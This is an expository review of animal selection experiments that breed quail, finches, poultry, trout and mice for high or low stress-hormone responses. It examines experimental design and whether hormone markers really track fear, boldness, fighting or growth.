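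Small lines can lose, by chance, the gene variants they need to respond to selection. *Genetic drift precluded adaptation of an insect seed predator* describes a long selection experiment in which an insect failed to adapt to a new host plant, and attributes the failure to this kind of loss. So if the target trait doesn't change in one small line, the line may have lost the variants it needed, and the result may be only weak evidence about the marker.

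"No significant difference" is weak evidence of decoupling by itself. The researcher should also check which effects the data can exclude. If the formula predicted an effect of 0.8 SD, a margin of error running from −0.1 to 0.1 SD means the prediction has failed, while one running from −0.5 to 0.9 SD leaves the question open.

### Replicates and controls

Replicate lines help separate the effects of selection from those of drift. Falconer selected six replicates in the same way, each with a large, a small and a control line. Even in body weight, the selected trait, the replicates responded very differently. The *realized heritability*, the response divided by the amount of selection applied, ranged from 25% to 46% in the large lines and from 16% to 50% in the small ones. Falconer argued that finding the same difference in another trait in all six replicates would be firm evidence of a physiological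 connection.

Fewer replicates give weaker evidence. If only drift separates the lines, every ranking of their averages is equally likely. Two high lines would rank above two low lines once in six experiments, three above three once in 20, and four above four once in 70. Adding control lines makes the expected ranking less likely to occur by chance. *Response to 30 Generations of Selection for Open-Field Activity in Laboratory Mice* describes an experiment with two high, two control and two low lines, in which the low-active mice defecated about seven times as much as the high-active ones. Drift alone would rank both high lines first, both controls next and both low lines last only once in 90 experiments.

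The statistical analysis has to treat the line as the unit, not the animal. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* uses a standard model with one term for selection and another for differences between replicate lines under the same selection. The effect of selection has to be large relative to the differences between replicates. But a few lines give only a rough estimate of those differences. Walsh calculates that even with ten lines, the true variance between them could be anywhere from about half to more than three times the estimate.

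Researchers can now make the same comparison across the genome. *Pollution‐Driven Selection in a Non‐Biting Midge* (2026) measures how similarly variant frequencies changed in replicate populations over eight generations. Changes from drift should be uncorrelated across populations, so parallel changes point to shared selection. Separating selection from drift can still be imprecise. *High Resolution Genomic Scans Reveal Genetic Architecture Controlling Alcohol Preference* estimates that selection fixed about 255,000 variants in rats bred for high or low alcohol preference, give or take 94,000.

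Unselected control lines help separate the effects of selection from changes that would have happened anyway. In Falconer's experiment, fertility, litter size and survival to weaning declined in the control lines as well as the selected ones. Without controls, he could have attributed the whole decline in the large lines to selection, though they ended only a little below the controls. The small lines had clearly declined more than the controls, ending at about half their productivity.

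A control has to come from the same founders and live under the same conditions as the selected animals. Majdak and colleagues criticise research on the spontaneously hypertensive rat, which was bred for high blood pressure and is also hyperactive. Researchers usually compare it with the Wistar-Kyoto rat, which is often less active than other rats and which some have proposed as a model of depression. The hypertensive rat may therefore seem more hyperactive than it is.

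### Crosses and reciprocal tests

Replicates and controls cannot show whether the same genes affect both the marker and the target trait. If one gene affects the marker and a neighbouring gene affects the target, their variants may already have been associated in the founders, and every replicate could inherit that association. Falconer kept his stock for 15 generations before selecting, partly to break up such associations.

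Crossing the lines is a more direct check. Rhodes and Kawecki (2009), in *Behavior and Neurobiology*, include line-cross analysis among their methods for studying how behaviour evolves. One version starts by mating animals from the high line with animals from the low line. Their offspring all carry one set of genes from each line, so they reveal little about whether the marker and target are connected. When those offspring mate with each other, the grandchildren inherit the two lines' genes in new combinations. If drift separated the lines in the target through genes on other chromosomes, grandchildren with a high marker will be no more likely than the rest to have a high target. If the same genes affect both, marker and target will still tend to go together.

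The method would need more than 500 grandchildren to reliably detect a correlation of 0.12, as in the invented example. This cross also cannot distinguish one gene with two effects from two genes close together on a chromosome, because genes that close rarely separate in one round of mating.

The reciprocal test needs a separate set of lines, selected on the target and then measured for the marker. Crabbe, Phillips and colleagues (1990), in *Estimation of Genetic Correlation*, discuss this test for mice and rats bred for their reactions to drugs. For both tests to show the same false association, drift would have to produce it independently in each set of lines, which is much less likely than producing it once.

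Correlations between individual animals within a selected line are a poor substitute for either method. Crabbe and colleagues point out that these correlations can change as selection uses up the genetic variation in the selected trait.

### How to judge a breeding experiment

The first things to check are the direction of the result for the target trait itself and, where the formula predicts its size, whether the size matches.

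If the target trait changes consistently in several replicate lines, selection is the likely cause. A change in a single pair of lines is suggestive, and more convincing if it exceeds the calculated limits of drift or if a reciprocal test gives a consistent result. An unselected control line shows whether the high line, the low line or both have changed.

The test of the target trait must also be independent of the marker. If breeders select quail for a small hormone response to restraint, a small hormone response to crating shows only that the marker works in a second situation. To find out whether the birds are less afraid, someone has to observe their behaviour, preferably in several kinds of test and without knowing which line each bird comes from. A hormone might make birds more active without making them less fearful, so a test that depends only on movement is weaker evidence than a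 set of tests in which fear would make birds move more in some and less in others.

An experiment supports its marker if the target trait changes in the expected direction in an independent test and drift is an unlikely explanation. The result counts as decoupling if the marker changed but a test sensitive enough to detect the expected change in the target found none. If the experiment was too small or the test too poor to tell, the result is unclear, even if the paper reports "no effect".

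## Stress hormones and fear in poultry and other birds

Fear makes a bird's adrenal glands release corticosterone, so poultry scientists hoped to get calmer birds by breeding from those that released little of it. But the hormone's release is the last step in a chain that starts in the brain, and selection can change any step. A bird may release less because it is harder to frighten, or because its adrenal glands respond weakly when it is frightened.

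### From the brain to the blood sample

When a bird meets a threat, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). CRF makes the nearby pituitary gland release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood, and ACTH makes the adrenal glands, near the kidneys, produce corticosterone. Corticosterone frees stored energy and affects immunity, reproduction and behaviour. It also makes the hypothalamus and pituitary release less CRF and ACTH, which helps to end the response. Physiologists call this chain the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis. In fish, pigs and humans, the main hormone at the end of the chain is cortisol.

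Chua (2003), in *Corticosterone responses to stressors and the regulation of the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis*, states that corticosterone in birds usually peaks within 10 to 15 minutes and falls over 30 to 60 minutes once the threat has gone. Researchers therefore have to sample blood quickly to measure the resting level. *Endocrine mechanisms, behavioral phenotypes and plasticity* describes a standard procedure for wild birds in which researchers take the first sample within three minutes of capture.

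A single blood sample taken after restraint cannot distinguish a bird with a high hormone peak from one that recovers slowly, because it shows only the level at that moment. In *Does selection for behavioral and physiological performance traits alter glucocorticoid responsiveness*, Lipowska, Sadowska and colleagues (2020) separately measured the resting level, the response to restraint, the maximum that the glands can produce after an injection of ACTH, and the recovery. They point out that resting and stress levels of the hormone act mainly through different receptors, so a change in one need not have the same effects as a change in the other.

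The sample also does not show how much of the hormone reaches the tissues. Much of it is bound to a protein in the blood, corticosteroid-binding globulin, which limits the amount that does. Malisch, Satterlee and colleagues found in *How acute is the acute stress response?* that the level of this protein in quail had changed a day after a single stressful event. Two birds with the same reading can therefore have different amounts of corticosterone reaching their brains. *Genetic variation of hypothalamic pituitary adrenal axis activity in farm animals* lists three known sources of inherited differences: the adrenal glands' sensitivity to ACTH, the binding protein and the hormone's receptor. It adds that the same change in hormone level can have different consequences depending on which of these caused it.

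The choice of stressor also affects whether a breeder can tell birds apart. When Chua held quail by hand for 15 minutes, every bird gave its maximum response, which would leave a breeder no differences to select on. Fifteen minutes in a mechanical restraint produced differences between birds, but responses varied more between tests of the same bird than between birds. If so, the heritability of a single reading must be below one half. Published estimates for corticosterone in birds range from about 0.05 to 0.30, which is high enough for selection to work, though slowly.

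### The Louisiana quail

In 1988, Satterlee and Johnson, at Louisiana State University, described the first twelve generations of their high and low lines of Japanese quail. To test a bird, they held it still in a crush cage, a metal basket, for about five minutes and then took a blood sample.

The difference between the lines persisted when Satterlee and colleagues stopped selecting for two generations. In the second of these, generation 26, corticosterone after restraint averaged 13.1 nanograms per millilitre in the high line and 6.8 in the low line. Later descriptions differ on the size of the gap. Shumaker and colleagues report corticosterone about a third lower in the low line than in the high line, while *Acute Heat Stress Alters the Expression of Orexin System in Quail Muscle* reports it 66% lower. The differences in generations 26 and 27, 48% and 57%, fall between these two figures.

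These are averages, and the lines overlap a good deal. Some high-line quail hardly respond to handling and some low-line quail respond strongly, so a bird's line is a poor guide to its hormone response.

Selection changed the corticosterone response to stress but not the resting level. In *Japanese quail (Coturnix japonica) as a novel model*, undisturbed birds of the two lines did not differ significantly, but they did differ immediately after 15 minutes of handling, and again half an hour and an hour later. The low line also releases less corticosterone in the cold, in crates, without food or water, and in tense social groups. The marker therefore predicts the hormonal response to a range of stressors besides the crush cage, but these results are not evidence about fear.

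The evidence about fear comes from behaviour tests that Bryan Jones of the Roslin Institute in Scotland, Satterlee and others began publishing in 1992. One of them measures *tonic immobility*, a natural reaction to being caught by a predator. As *Fearfulness Affects Quail Maternal Care and Subsequent Offspring Development* explains, the experimenter lays the bird on its back, holds it down for a few seconds, lets go and times how long it lies still before standing up. Researchers treat a longer time as a sign of greater fear. By this measure, the low line was less fearful than the high line. In the first open-field test, also in 1992, low-line chicks froze less and started walking sooner. In 1994 Jones and others reported that the low line avoided unfamiliar objects less. Satterlee and Marin add that it also kept less distance from experimenters, though that result was unpublished when they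 wrote.

Low-line birds also struggled more in the crush cage, where a frightened quail usually goes still and silent. They were less timid in the "hole-in-the-wall" test, which measures how long a bird takes to come out of a sheltered box into the open. *Timidity in Japanese Quail* (Jones, Satterlee and Cadd, 1999) also used this test.

These results are impressively consistent, but they have some weaknesses. Most of the tests treat movement as a sign of less fear. The low line is also more sociable, so a low-line bird alone in a box may walk about because it is looking for company. There is also only one line of each kind, so genetic drift could explain all the results.

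The open-field test by Satterlee and Marin compared the low line with the high line and left out the control, which is a problem for breeders in particular. The high line accounts for most of the hormone gap, so it may also account for most of the gap in behaviour. If so, selection made the high line unusually fearful, and a farmer who bought the low line would get birds not much calmer than ordinary quail.

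### Growth and puberty

The low-line quail are also heavier and lay earlier, and stress harms their bones less. Satterlee and colleagues did include the control line when they studied puberty in males. They measured the cloacal gland, which grows with testosterone and produces a foam that the male transfers in mating. At 42 days, its area averaged 126 square millimetres in the low line, 104 in the control line and 93 in the high line. The difference between the control and high lines was not significant. Foam had appeared in 30 of 60 low-line males, 26 controls and 18 high-line males.

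This pattern does not fit the hormone readings very well. The high line's corticosterone level is much further from the control's than the low line's is, so if corticosterone delays puberty in proportion to its level, the high line should have changed most, but the low line did. Satterlee and colleagues noticed that the high line's result was inconsistent with experiments in which extra corticosterone or stress slowed the development of male birds. They suggest that the doses in some of those experiments may have been unnaturally large. Drift in the low line is another possible explanation. The low line's early puberty is useful to breeders whatever its cause.

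### Where in the chain the lines differ

Part of the difference is in the adrenal glands themselves. *Steroidogenic properties of isolated adrenocortical cells from Japanese quail* (1988) compared adrenal cells from high-line and random-bred birds outside the body. Without stimulation, both kinds of cell made similar amounts of corticosterone. When fully stimulated with ACTH, high-line cells made 89% more. The difference was the same with a substance that mimics the messenger ACTH triggers inside the cell, so it cannot lie only in the receptor that detects ACTH. But when given pregnenolone, a raw material for corticosterone, high-line cells made 34% less than the others, so they had less capacity for the final steps of production despite their stronger response to ACTH. The glands of high-line birds were also 14 to 16% heavier.

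The two lines could be equally frightened and differ only in how their glands respond. But ACTH also makes the adrenal glands grow, so years of stronger signals from the brain could instead have produced the larger glands. The experiment also did not include the low line, which is the one breeders would want.

Chua's results suggest the opposite. He injected a moderate dose of ACTH into unselected quail with high or low responses to restraint. Both groups produced similar amounts of corticosterone, so their differences arise above the adrenal gland, in the pituitary or the brain. One might have expected selection on the same kind of measurement to change those parts. The two findings are compatible if much of the variation Chua saw was not inherited, since only inherited differences build up over generations. The Louisiana stock may also have carried different gene variants.

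Genome sequencing has not settled the question, because genetic drift could account for many of the differences found between the lines. Shumaker and colleagues found 2,886 protein-changing variants that were nearly fixed in one line and missing from the other, many of them in genes for immunity and the nervous system.

### Breeding for fear and checking the hormone

Since the 1980s, French researchers have run the reverse experiment, breeding Japanese quail for long or short tonic immobility. The long-immobility line behaves more fearfully in several other tests. If the genes that raise corticosterone also raise fear, the short-immobility line should release less of the hormone.

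Hazard, Couty and colleagues (2008), in *Intensity and duration of corticosterone response to stressful situations in Japanese quail*, restrained birds from a more fearful and a less fearful line in several ways. The less fearful line had higher corticosterone after being held by hand for two minutes or kept in a crush cage, and the difference after the crush cage lasted up to two hours. Milder events, such as one minute of holding, isolation or a new object, raised the hormone equally in both lines. Individual birds showed the same pattern after a single test of tonic immobility. Those that lay still for longer had less corticosterone at the end.

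This directly conflicts with the Louisiana result, because Satterlee and Johnson chose parents by their response to the crush cage. A high response was associated with more fear in Louisiana and less fear in France. A genetic correlation in one population could explain both results only if it changed during selection, as it does in the model by Bohren and colleagues. But the two programmes also began with different birds, and drift could have produced either result.

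Another possibility is that "fear" covers several traits. *Behavioural and endocrine fear responses in Japanese quail* (2007) put an unfamiliar object into the birds' home cages without handling them. Both French lines responded to a similar degree, avoiding the object, pacing and releasing corticosterone, although they differ greatly in tonic immobility. Richard, Land and colleagues (2010), in *Human Handling and Presentation of a Novel Object*, concluded that handling and novelty evoke independent dimensions of fear. If so, selecting on tonic immobility would change how birds react to being caught but not how they react to new things. The Louisiana lines do differ in their avoidance of new objects, so the two programmes may have changed different kinds of fear.

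Lipowska and colleagues cite great tits in which selection for personality also changed the corticosterone response to stress. This supports a genetic connection between behaviour and the hormone, but the direction of that connection in quail is still disputed.

### Zebra finches

Evans, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Heritability of corticosterone response and changes in life history traits*, used a stronger design, with two high, two low and two control lines of zebra finches. They selected on corticosterone levels after a mild stressor. Over four generations, realized heritability was about 20% in the high lines, and the high and low lines came to differ two- to threefold, about as much as the quail did after 27 generations.

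The low lines did not differ significantly from the controls, because the response fell in the controls too. Evans and colleagues suspect that all the birds were becoming used to their housing. In both species, the high lines diverged considerably from ordinary birds, while the low lines diverged little or not at all. This is a problem for using the method to produce calm animals.

Selection did not consistently change clutch size, the number of broods, the number of young fledged or mortality, and males from the different lines had similar testosterone levels. With only two lines of each kind, the experiment could have missed modest effects. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a weaker hormone response generally makes birds more productive, as it seemed to in quail.

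The finches' behaviour changed in the opposite direction from that of the Louisiana quail. *Speed of exploration and risk-taking behavior are linked to corticosterone titres* (Martins, Roberts and colleagues, 2007) reported that high-line finches took more risks than birds of the other lines. Individuals with more corticosterone also explored more in the low lines, but not in the high lines. A breeder who chose low-corticosterone finches to get bolder birds would therefore have chosen the wrong ones. In *Mate choice in zebra finches* (Roberts, Buchanan and colleagues, 2007), females preferred low-line males, and males with the least corticosterone in their blood.

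The finch results concern risk-taking, which is a different behaviour from the tonic immobility measured in quail, so they do not refute the quail results. Still, they make it unsafe to assume, without testing the behaviour in each species, that the method will also work in chickens and turkeys, as Satterlee and Marin hoped.

### Chickens, turkeys and disease

Breeders had tried similar selection in larger poultry before the quail lines existed. In the early 1970s, Brown and Nestor bred turkeys for high or low corticosterone after exposure to cold. *Adrenal responses in high and low ACTH response lines of chickens* (1975) tested chickens from lines with a high or low response to ACTH under acute heat stress. Injected ACTH bypasses the brain and pituitary, so selecting on the response to it mostly changes the adrenal glands and does not directly favour birds that are harder to frighten.

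Researchers at Virginia Polytechnic Institute studied chickens bred for high or low corticosterone under social stress, such as the fighting when unfamiliar birds are put together. *Cell-mediated immunity in Marek's disease virus-infected chickens* reports that when both lines were infected with this tumour-causing virus, high-line birds had more tumours and died more often than low-line birds. Their white blood cells multiplied less when stimulated and, under sustained social stress, killed foreign cells less effectively.

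One pair of lines could differ in disease resistance by chance, but the same work includes separate evidence that the hormone matters. Sick birds received metyrapone, a drug that stops the adrenal glands from making corticosterone. Their white cells became better at killing for a time, and tumours began to shrink. Corticosterone therefore seems to be one of the causes of poor resistance to this virus, and a breeder who lowers it acts on the disease directly. The case for using corticosterone to reduce fear is weaker, because the hormone may be mostly a consequence of fear, and lowering it need not make birds less fearful.

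### Less fearful, or only less reactive?

In *Effects of repeated restraint in Japanese quail*, Jones, Satterlee and colleagues (2000) suggested two explanations for their quail results. Low-line birds may be less fearful, or they may cope with danger actively, by struggling and escaping, while high-line birds cope passively, by keeping still. In the second case, both lines could be equally afraid.

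Jones and colleagues restrained young males in the crush cage for five minutes on successive days. Both lines struggled more over the days, which the researchers interpreted as the birds getting used to the cage. But the high line's hormone response grew over the same period, while the low line's showed no detectable change. If more struggling means less fear, the high-line birds were becoming less afraid while releasing more corticosterone. If it means more fear, the low line's greater struggling in earlier tests is not evidence that those birds were calm. In either case, one of the two measurements is a poor indicator of fear in these birds.

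The test with unfamiliar objects is better evidence that the low line is less fearful. A bird that copes actively should hurry away from something frightening, but low-line birds avoided unfamiliar objects less. Researchers could also test both lines and the control in situations where fear makes quail run.

Satterlee and Marin suggest a third explanation, that corticosterone itself suppresses movement above a threshold. They used it to explain why low-line birds became as inactive as high-line birds after restraint, although they did not measure the hormone during the test. The explanation is plausible for birds restrained an hour earlier but less convincing for undisturbed birds, because the lines have similar resting levels. A five-minute test also ends before corticosterone normally peaks, so hormone released during the test can hardly explain a difference in the first minute or two.

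A more direct check would be to give low-line quail enough corticosterone to match the high line, or give high-line quail metyrapone, and then repeat the fear tests. If the lines then behaved alike, the hormone would be causing the difference in behaviour; if they still differed, the cause would be elsewhere, probably in the brain. Measuring ACTH after a fright would also help, because if low-line birds release as much as high-line birds, their brains and pituitaries react just as strongly.

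Even then, corticosterone could have affected the birds before they hatched. *Fear Responses of Offspring from Divergent Quail Stress Response Line Hens* (Davis, Schmidt and colleagues, 2008) starts from evidence that hens treated with corticosterone put more of it into their eggs, and that chicks exposed to more of it in the egg avoid people more. Raising chicks of both lines together does not remove this influence, but crossing the lines in both directions would help to reveal it. Apart from the sex chromosomes, chicks with a high-line mother and a low-line father inherit the same mix of genes as chicks from the reverse cross. If the chicks with high-line mothers are more fearful, the egg is a likely reason.

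## Stress hormones and behaviour in trout, pigs and mice

Farmed fish are crowded, netted and moved, and each disturbance raises their cortisol. Long periods of high cortisol slow growth, harm reproduction and weaken immunity. In the 1990s Tom Pottinger and Toby Carrick, at a freshwater laboratory on Windermere in England, began breeding rainbow trout for their cortisol response to produce better farmed fish. They were unsure whether fish with a high or low response would do better, so they bred a line of each. Pottinger and Carrick (1999) acknowledged in *A comparison of plasma glucose and plasma cortisol as selection markers* that the stress response helps animals survive, so fish with a weak one might be at a disadvantage.

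### Breeding the trout lines

Selecting trout on cortisol makes sense only if a fish's response to stress lasts. Pottinger, Pickering and Hurley (1992), in *Consistency in the stress response of individuals*, tested 240 fish from each of two strains every month for five months and found some with consistently high or low cortisol responses. Pottinger and Carrick (1999), in *Modification of the plasma cortisol response to stress in rainbow trout*, chose the parents of their lines similarly. Once a month for five months, they confined six or seven fish together in a small tank for three hours and then took blood. They averaged each fish's five cortisol readings and bred from the four highest and four lowest fish in each holding tank of about 25.

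Averaging mattered because single readings vary so much. One female had 122 nanograms of cortisol per millilitre in March and 9 in July, but her average was among the four lowest in her tank. A breeder with only the March reading would have ranked her near the middle of the tank and not selected her.

Stress also raises blood glucose, which a farmer can measure on the spot with a portable meter, so Pottinger and Carrick checked whether glucose could replace cortisol as the marker. The two measures identified different fish. Females with high and low cortisol responses had almost the same glucose after confinement, at 159 and 150 milligrams per decilitre respectively. Stress responsiveness in trout is therefore at least two traits, even without considering behaviour.

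Fungal disease killed most of the original males, so all the fathers came from a second strain. The first generation consisted of 15 high families, 14 low families and six from unselected parents. After confinement, cortisol averaged 178 and 81 nanograms per millilitre in the most extreme high and low families, and 126 in the unselected fish. Undisturbed fish had the same level in both lines, about 8.

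Pottinger and Carrick reported a heritability of 0.41, but this is the r² of their graph of offspring against parents, which measures how closely the points fit the line. Heritability is usually estimated from the slope of that line, which was 0.90. This is probably too high, because the offspring were tested at different ages from their parents and often had much larger responses. In the next generation the slope was 0.56. Fevolden, Røed and Fjalestad, in *Selection response of cortisol and lysozyme in rainbow trout*, obtained a realized heritability of 0.50 from separate lines, so about 0.5 is a reasonable estimate. That is high for a hormone response, and it explains why the trout diverged in one generation when the quail needed many.

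Selection also clearly lowered the low line's hormone response below that of unselected fish, whereas the response of the low-hormone quail had hardly fallen below that of unselected quail. In the second generation of trout, cortisol after an hour's confinement averaged 40 in the low line, 63 in unselected fish and 88 in the high line, and only the low line differed significantly from the unselected fish.

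It is less clear whether confinement alarms the low-line fish less. *Extinction of a conditioned response in rainbow trout* (Moreira, Pulman and Pottinger, 2004) reports that during stress the two lines have indistinguishable levels of ACTH, the pituitary hormone that triggers cortisol release. Much of the difference in cortisol therefore probably arises in the gland that makes it or in how fast the body clears it. However, *Behavioral and neuroendocrine correlates of selection for stress responsiveness in rainbow trout* (Øverli, Winberg and Pottinger, 2005) reports that stress raised serotonin, dopamine and norepinephrine more in the brain stems of high-line fish than in those of low-line fish.

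### Fights

The largest behavioural difference is in fighting. Young trout defend territories, and when two share a small tank, one soon chases the other into a corner. In *Stress responsiveness affects dominant-subordinate relationships in rainbow trout*, Pottinger and Carrick put a high-line and a low-line fish of equal length on either side of a partition, gave them four days to settle, then removed it. Three hours later, observers who did not know which fish was which scored the behaviour of both. The low-line fish was dominant in 43 of the 46 pairs with a clear winner.

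A win rate of 93% implies a gap of at least two standard deviations in fighting ability, if ability varies normally within each line. Henderson estimates that drift alone seldom separates moderately inbred lines by that much, so selection on cortisol probably caused most of the gap. But the lines differed in cortisol by only about one and a half standard deviations. A target trait can move further than its marker only if it is more heritable than the marker and the two are closely correlated. Cortisol is already quite heritable, so drift may have widened the gap in fighting ability. There is only one line of each kind, and Pottinger and Carrick bred the second generation from just a few of the most extreme families.

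The fights also provided evidence against cortisol as the direct cause of winning. One high-line family responded to confinement no more strongly than some low-line families did, yet its fish lost all four of their fights against low-line fish from families with similar or lower responses. No unselected fish fought, so the experiment cannot show whether selection made the low line more aggressive or the high line more submissive.

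### A journey that reversed the result

In 2005 researchers moved 150 adult trout of each line from Windermere to Norway. The fish had no food for five days and then spent two days in a tank lorry. *Behavioral plasticity in rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) with divergent coping styles* (Ruiz-Gomez, Kittilsen and colleagues, 2008) reports that low-line fish that had stayed in Windermere won 12 of 16 fights against the high line, but those that had travelled won only 4 of 19. A difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand experiments. But high-line fish still had about twice as much cortisol as low-line fish after confinement.

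Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues suspect that hunger was the cause. High-line fish lost about 12% of their weight on the journey and low-line fish about 6%, and hungry animals take more risks and fight harder for food. The few high-line fish that lost their fights had also lost less weight than the winners. Hunger explains the first weeks reasonably well, but it is harder to apply to the following summer, when the high-line fish still fed more readily in a new tank, although neither line now had the advantage in fights (the low line won 5 of 11). The Norwegian station had kept the fish in brackish water, so Ruiz-Gómez (2009), in *Decoupling aggression and risk-taking*, tested whether salt was responsible. High-line fish were ahead in fresh water too, so salt is an unlikely cause.

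When the offspring of the transported fish were tested at eight months old, they fought as their grandparents had, with low-line fish winning all 15 contests. The inherited difference in fighting had therefore survived, and the journey had only overridden it in the parents. A breeder could still regard this as a success for the marker, but the marker would be less useful to a farmer. Farmed fish are regularly transported and go without food beforehand, and after a lorry journey they may do the opposite of what the marker predicts in undisturbed fish.

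### Feeding in a new place

Trout often refuse food for days after being moved to an unfamiliar tank, and researchers treat an early return to feeding as a sign of boldness. *Differences in behaviour between rainbow trout selected for high- and low-stress responsiveness* (Øverli, Pottinger and colleagues, 2002) reports that 40% of adult females from the low line took food when kept alone in observation tanks, while none from the high line did. Later descriptions of the lines list quick feeding after a move as a characteristic of the low line, but the other tests do not support this.

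| Fish tested | Fed more readily | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation adult females, kept alone | Low line (40% against 0%) | Øverli and colleagues |
| Second-generation juveniles waiting to fight | No clear difference (12 low-line and 5 high-line fish never ate) | Pottinger and Carrick |
| Third-generation adults just after transport | High line | Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues |
| Transported adults a year later | High line | Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues |
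| Offspring of the transported fish | No difference | Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues |
| Juveniles hatched in Denmark from shipped eggs | High line (10 days against 20) | Ruiz-Gómez |

Transport cannot explain the last result, because those fish had travelled only as eggs. Ruiz-Gómez points out that the Danish fish had a shelter and had to leave it to find food, whereas in the earlier tests the food dropped in front of them. She suggests that high-line fish may use more energy and so need to look for food sooner. Whatever the cause, the difference is weak evidence that one line is bolder, because its direction depends on whether the tank contains a hiding place.

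### Learning and relearning

Moreira and colleagues used cortisol itself to measure memory. Every day for 18 days, they shut off the water supply to a tank for a few minutes, then exposed the fish to the air for a minute and confined them in shallow water. By the end, up to 70% of the fish released cortisol when the water stopped, before the air exposure and confinement. They then shut off the water once a week without exposing or confining the fish. The high line's learned response had disappeared by day 14, while the low line's was still present on day 14 but gone by day 21.

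They doubted that cortisol was responsible. Undisturbed fish of the two lines have similar levels, and studies of mammals suggest that a burst of the hormone just after training strengthens a memory, which would have helped the high line. But in *The effect of elevated blood cortisol levels*, Barreto, Volpato and Pottinger (2006) gave unselected trout slow-release cortisol implants and trained them in a similar way. Fish with cortisol lost the learned response by day 5, while fish with an empty implant kept it. This experiment, one of the few on these questions to change the hormone directly, makes cortisol a more plausible cause. However, an implant raises cortisol all day, whereas the high line has more of it only during and after stress.

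"Memory" may also be the wrong word. Once confinement no longer follows when the water stops, a fish that stops responding may have forgotten that the signal used to predict confinement, or may have learned faster that it no longer does. An experiment by Ruiz-Gómez fits the second explanation better. She trained ten young fish from each line to leave a shelter, cross an open area and find food in one arm of a maze. After both lines had learned the task, she put the food in the open area, on their route. High-line fish typically found it in 46 seconds, and low-line fish in 976. All ten low-line fish swam over the food on their way to the maze, compared with one high-line fish.

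When she returned the food to its usual arm and placed a blue rubber stopper in the open area, low-line fish reached the food in 23 seconds. High-line fish took 1,532 seconds because many were slow to leave the shelter. The low line's lack of attention to change had made it slower in the first test but made it faster in this one, so which line is better at finding food depends on what has changed in the tank.

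### Home and unfamiliar surroundings

In *Divergence in behavioural responses to stress in two strains of rainbow trout*, Schjolden, Backström and colleagues (2005) gave the same four tests to 40 fish, 20 from each line. For two of the tests, they added a much smaller fish to each fish's home tank and later an unfamiliar object. When the object appeared, both lines reduced their movement by similar amounts. The other two tests took place outside the home tanks. In a bare tank, low-line fish swam 563 centimetres in the first two minutes, against 312 for high-line fish. In a long channel with a better shelter upstream, low-line fish stayed in the starting cage for longer, 1,532 seconds on average against 899.

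Schjolden and colleagues concluded that the lines behave alike at home and differ in unfamiliar places, as selected lines of mice do. The results only partly support this rule. High-line fish attacked the small intruder significantly more often, even though they were in their own tank and the low line wins fights. Schjolden and colleagues argue that attacks decline once a fish has won, so the low-line fish may have attacked less because they won sooner, but the researchers did not record when each contest ended. In the maze experiment, the two lines also responded very differently to the stopper, although the fish had lived in their tanks for weeks and crossed the open area several times a day.

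Thomson, Watts and colleagues (2011), in *Physiological and genetic correlates of boldness*, also used a new object and timed how long each fish took to approach it. They found bold and shy fish in both lines. The high line had more cortisol after stress, as expected, but boldness was not directly related to the stress response or to the activity of eight genes in the brain. Schjolden's group had earlier found a similar result in unselected juvenile trout, whose cortisol response and behaviour were each consistent over time but not associated with each other.

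### Coping styles

Most of these researchers explain the differences between the trout lines by *coping styles*, which Jaap Koolhaas and others developed as an idea mainly from rodents. A coping style is a set of behavioural and physiological responses to stress that occur together and stay the same over time. Proactive animals fight or flee, take risks, form routines and release little cortisol or corticosterone. Reactive animals freeze or hide, avoid fights, notice changes in their surroundings and release more of these hormones. On this view, selection on cortisol changed a single underlying disposition in the trout, which produced all the differences in behaviour. Øverli, Winberg and Pottinger argued in their review that the same combination of traits exists in mammals and in unselected trout, so evolution has probably preserved it.

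The maze experiment is the best evidence for this interpretation. Proactive pigs and rodents were already known to persist with routines, and Ruiz-Gómez designed the experiment to find out whether low-line trout would too. They did in two tests, one where persistence should make them faster and one where it should make them slower. Proactive pigs are also slow to find food that has moved to the other arm of a maze, but contrary to prediction, the two trout lines found it equally quickly. Ruiz-Gómez thinks this change was too slight to reveal a difference, since the fish had always been free to visit both arms.

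Some of the other support is weaker because almost any result can be made to fit the theory. Schjolden and colleagues counted it as proactive when low-line fish swam more in the bare tank, since proactive animals are active under stress, and also when they stayed in the cage, since proactive animals are less flexible. If the fish had left the cage first, it would have been easy to call them bold. To test the theory, a researcher has to decide before each test what a proactive fish would do.

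A single disposition should also make fighting and feeding change together. They did at first, after the journey to Norway. A year later, the high line was still ahead in feeding but no longer in fights, and in the offspring the low line won every fight while feeding did not differ. The two behaviours can therefore change independently, and so can boldness and cortisol in individual fish. I think selection changed several responses, so general boldness is not a good description of what the low line inherited. Fighting ability is the most consistent of these responses, and a tendency to follow routines is a plausible second.

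### Growth

Pottinger and Carrick hoped that low responders would do better on farms, and growth is an obvious test of that. But the early evidence favoured high responders. Among the females tested as possible parents, high responders averaged 533 grams and low responders 422. The gap opened soon after all the fish had moved to less crowded tanks and then stayed much the same, so Pottinger and Carrick thought the high responders had settled in faster.

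In *Context dependent differences in growth of two rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) lines*, Pottinger (2006) compared the selected lines over two generations. The low line grew better in both generations when the lines were reared together, but growth did not differ significantly when they were reared separately. He attributed this to behaviour, because low-line fish probably take more of the food when they compete with high-line fish.

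If a farm switched entirely to the low line, its fish would have no high-line fish to outcompete, and the trial of separate rearing suggests that the farm would gain little or no extra growth. The low line's advantage in the mixed tanks may have come partly at the high line's expense, so those results alone would have been misleading. Breeding for competitive fish could even be harmful if they then compete with each other. The case for the low line would be stronger if it grew better than unselected fish in a tank of its own, under the frequent handling and crowding that the programme was meant to help fish tolerate.

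### Mice and pigs

Experiments on mice are another reason not to expect a low hormone response to go with the same behaviour in every species. In 2008 Chadi Touma and colleagues described lines of laboratory mice bred for high or low corticosterone after 15 minutes of restraint, as a model of human depression, which often involves an abnormal stress response. The high line was overactive in some of the behaviour tests, and the low line coped more passively. This is roughly the reverse of the coping-style pattern, in which animals with a low hormone response are expected to be more active, and of the result in the Louisiana quail, where low-line birds moved more. A breeder who used movement as a sign of low fear would judge the low line less fearful in quail but more fearful in mice.

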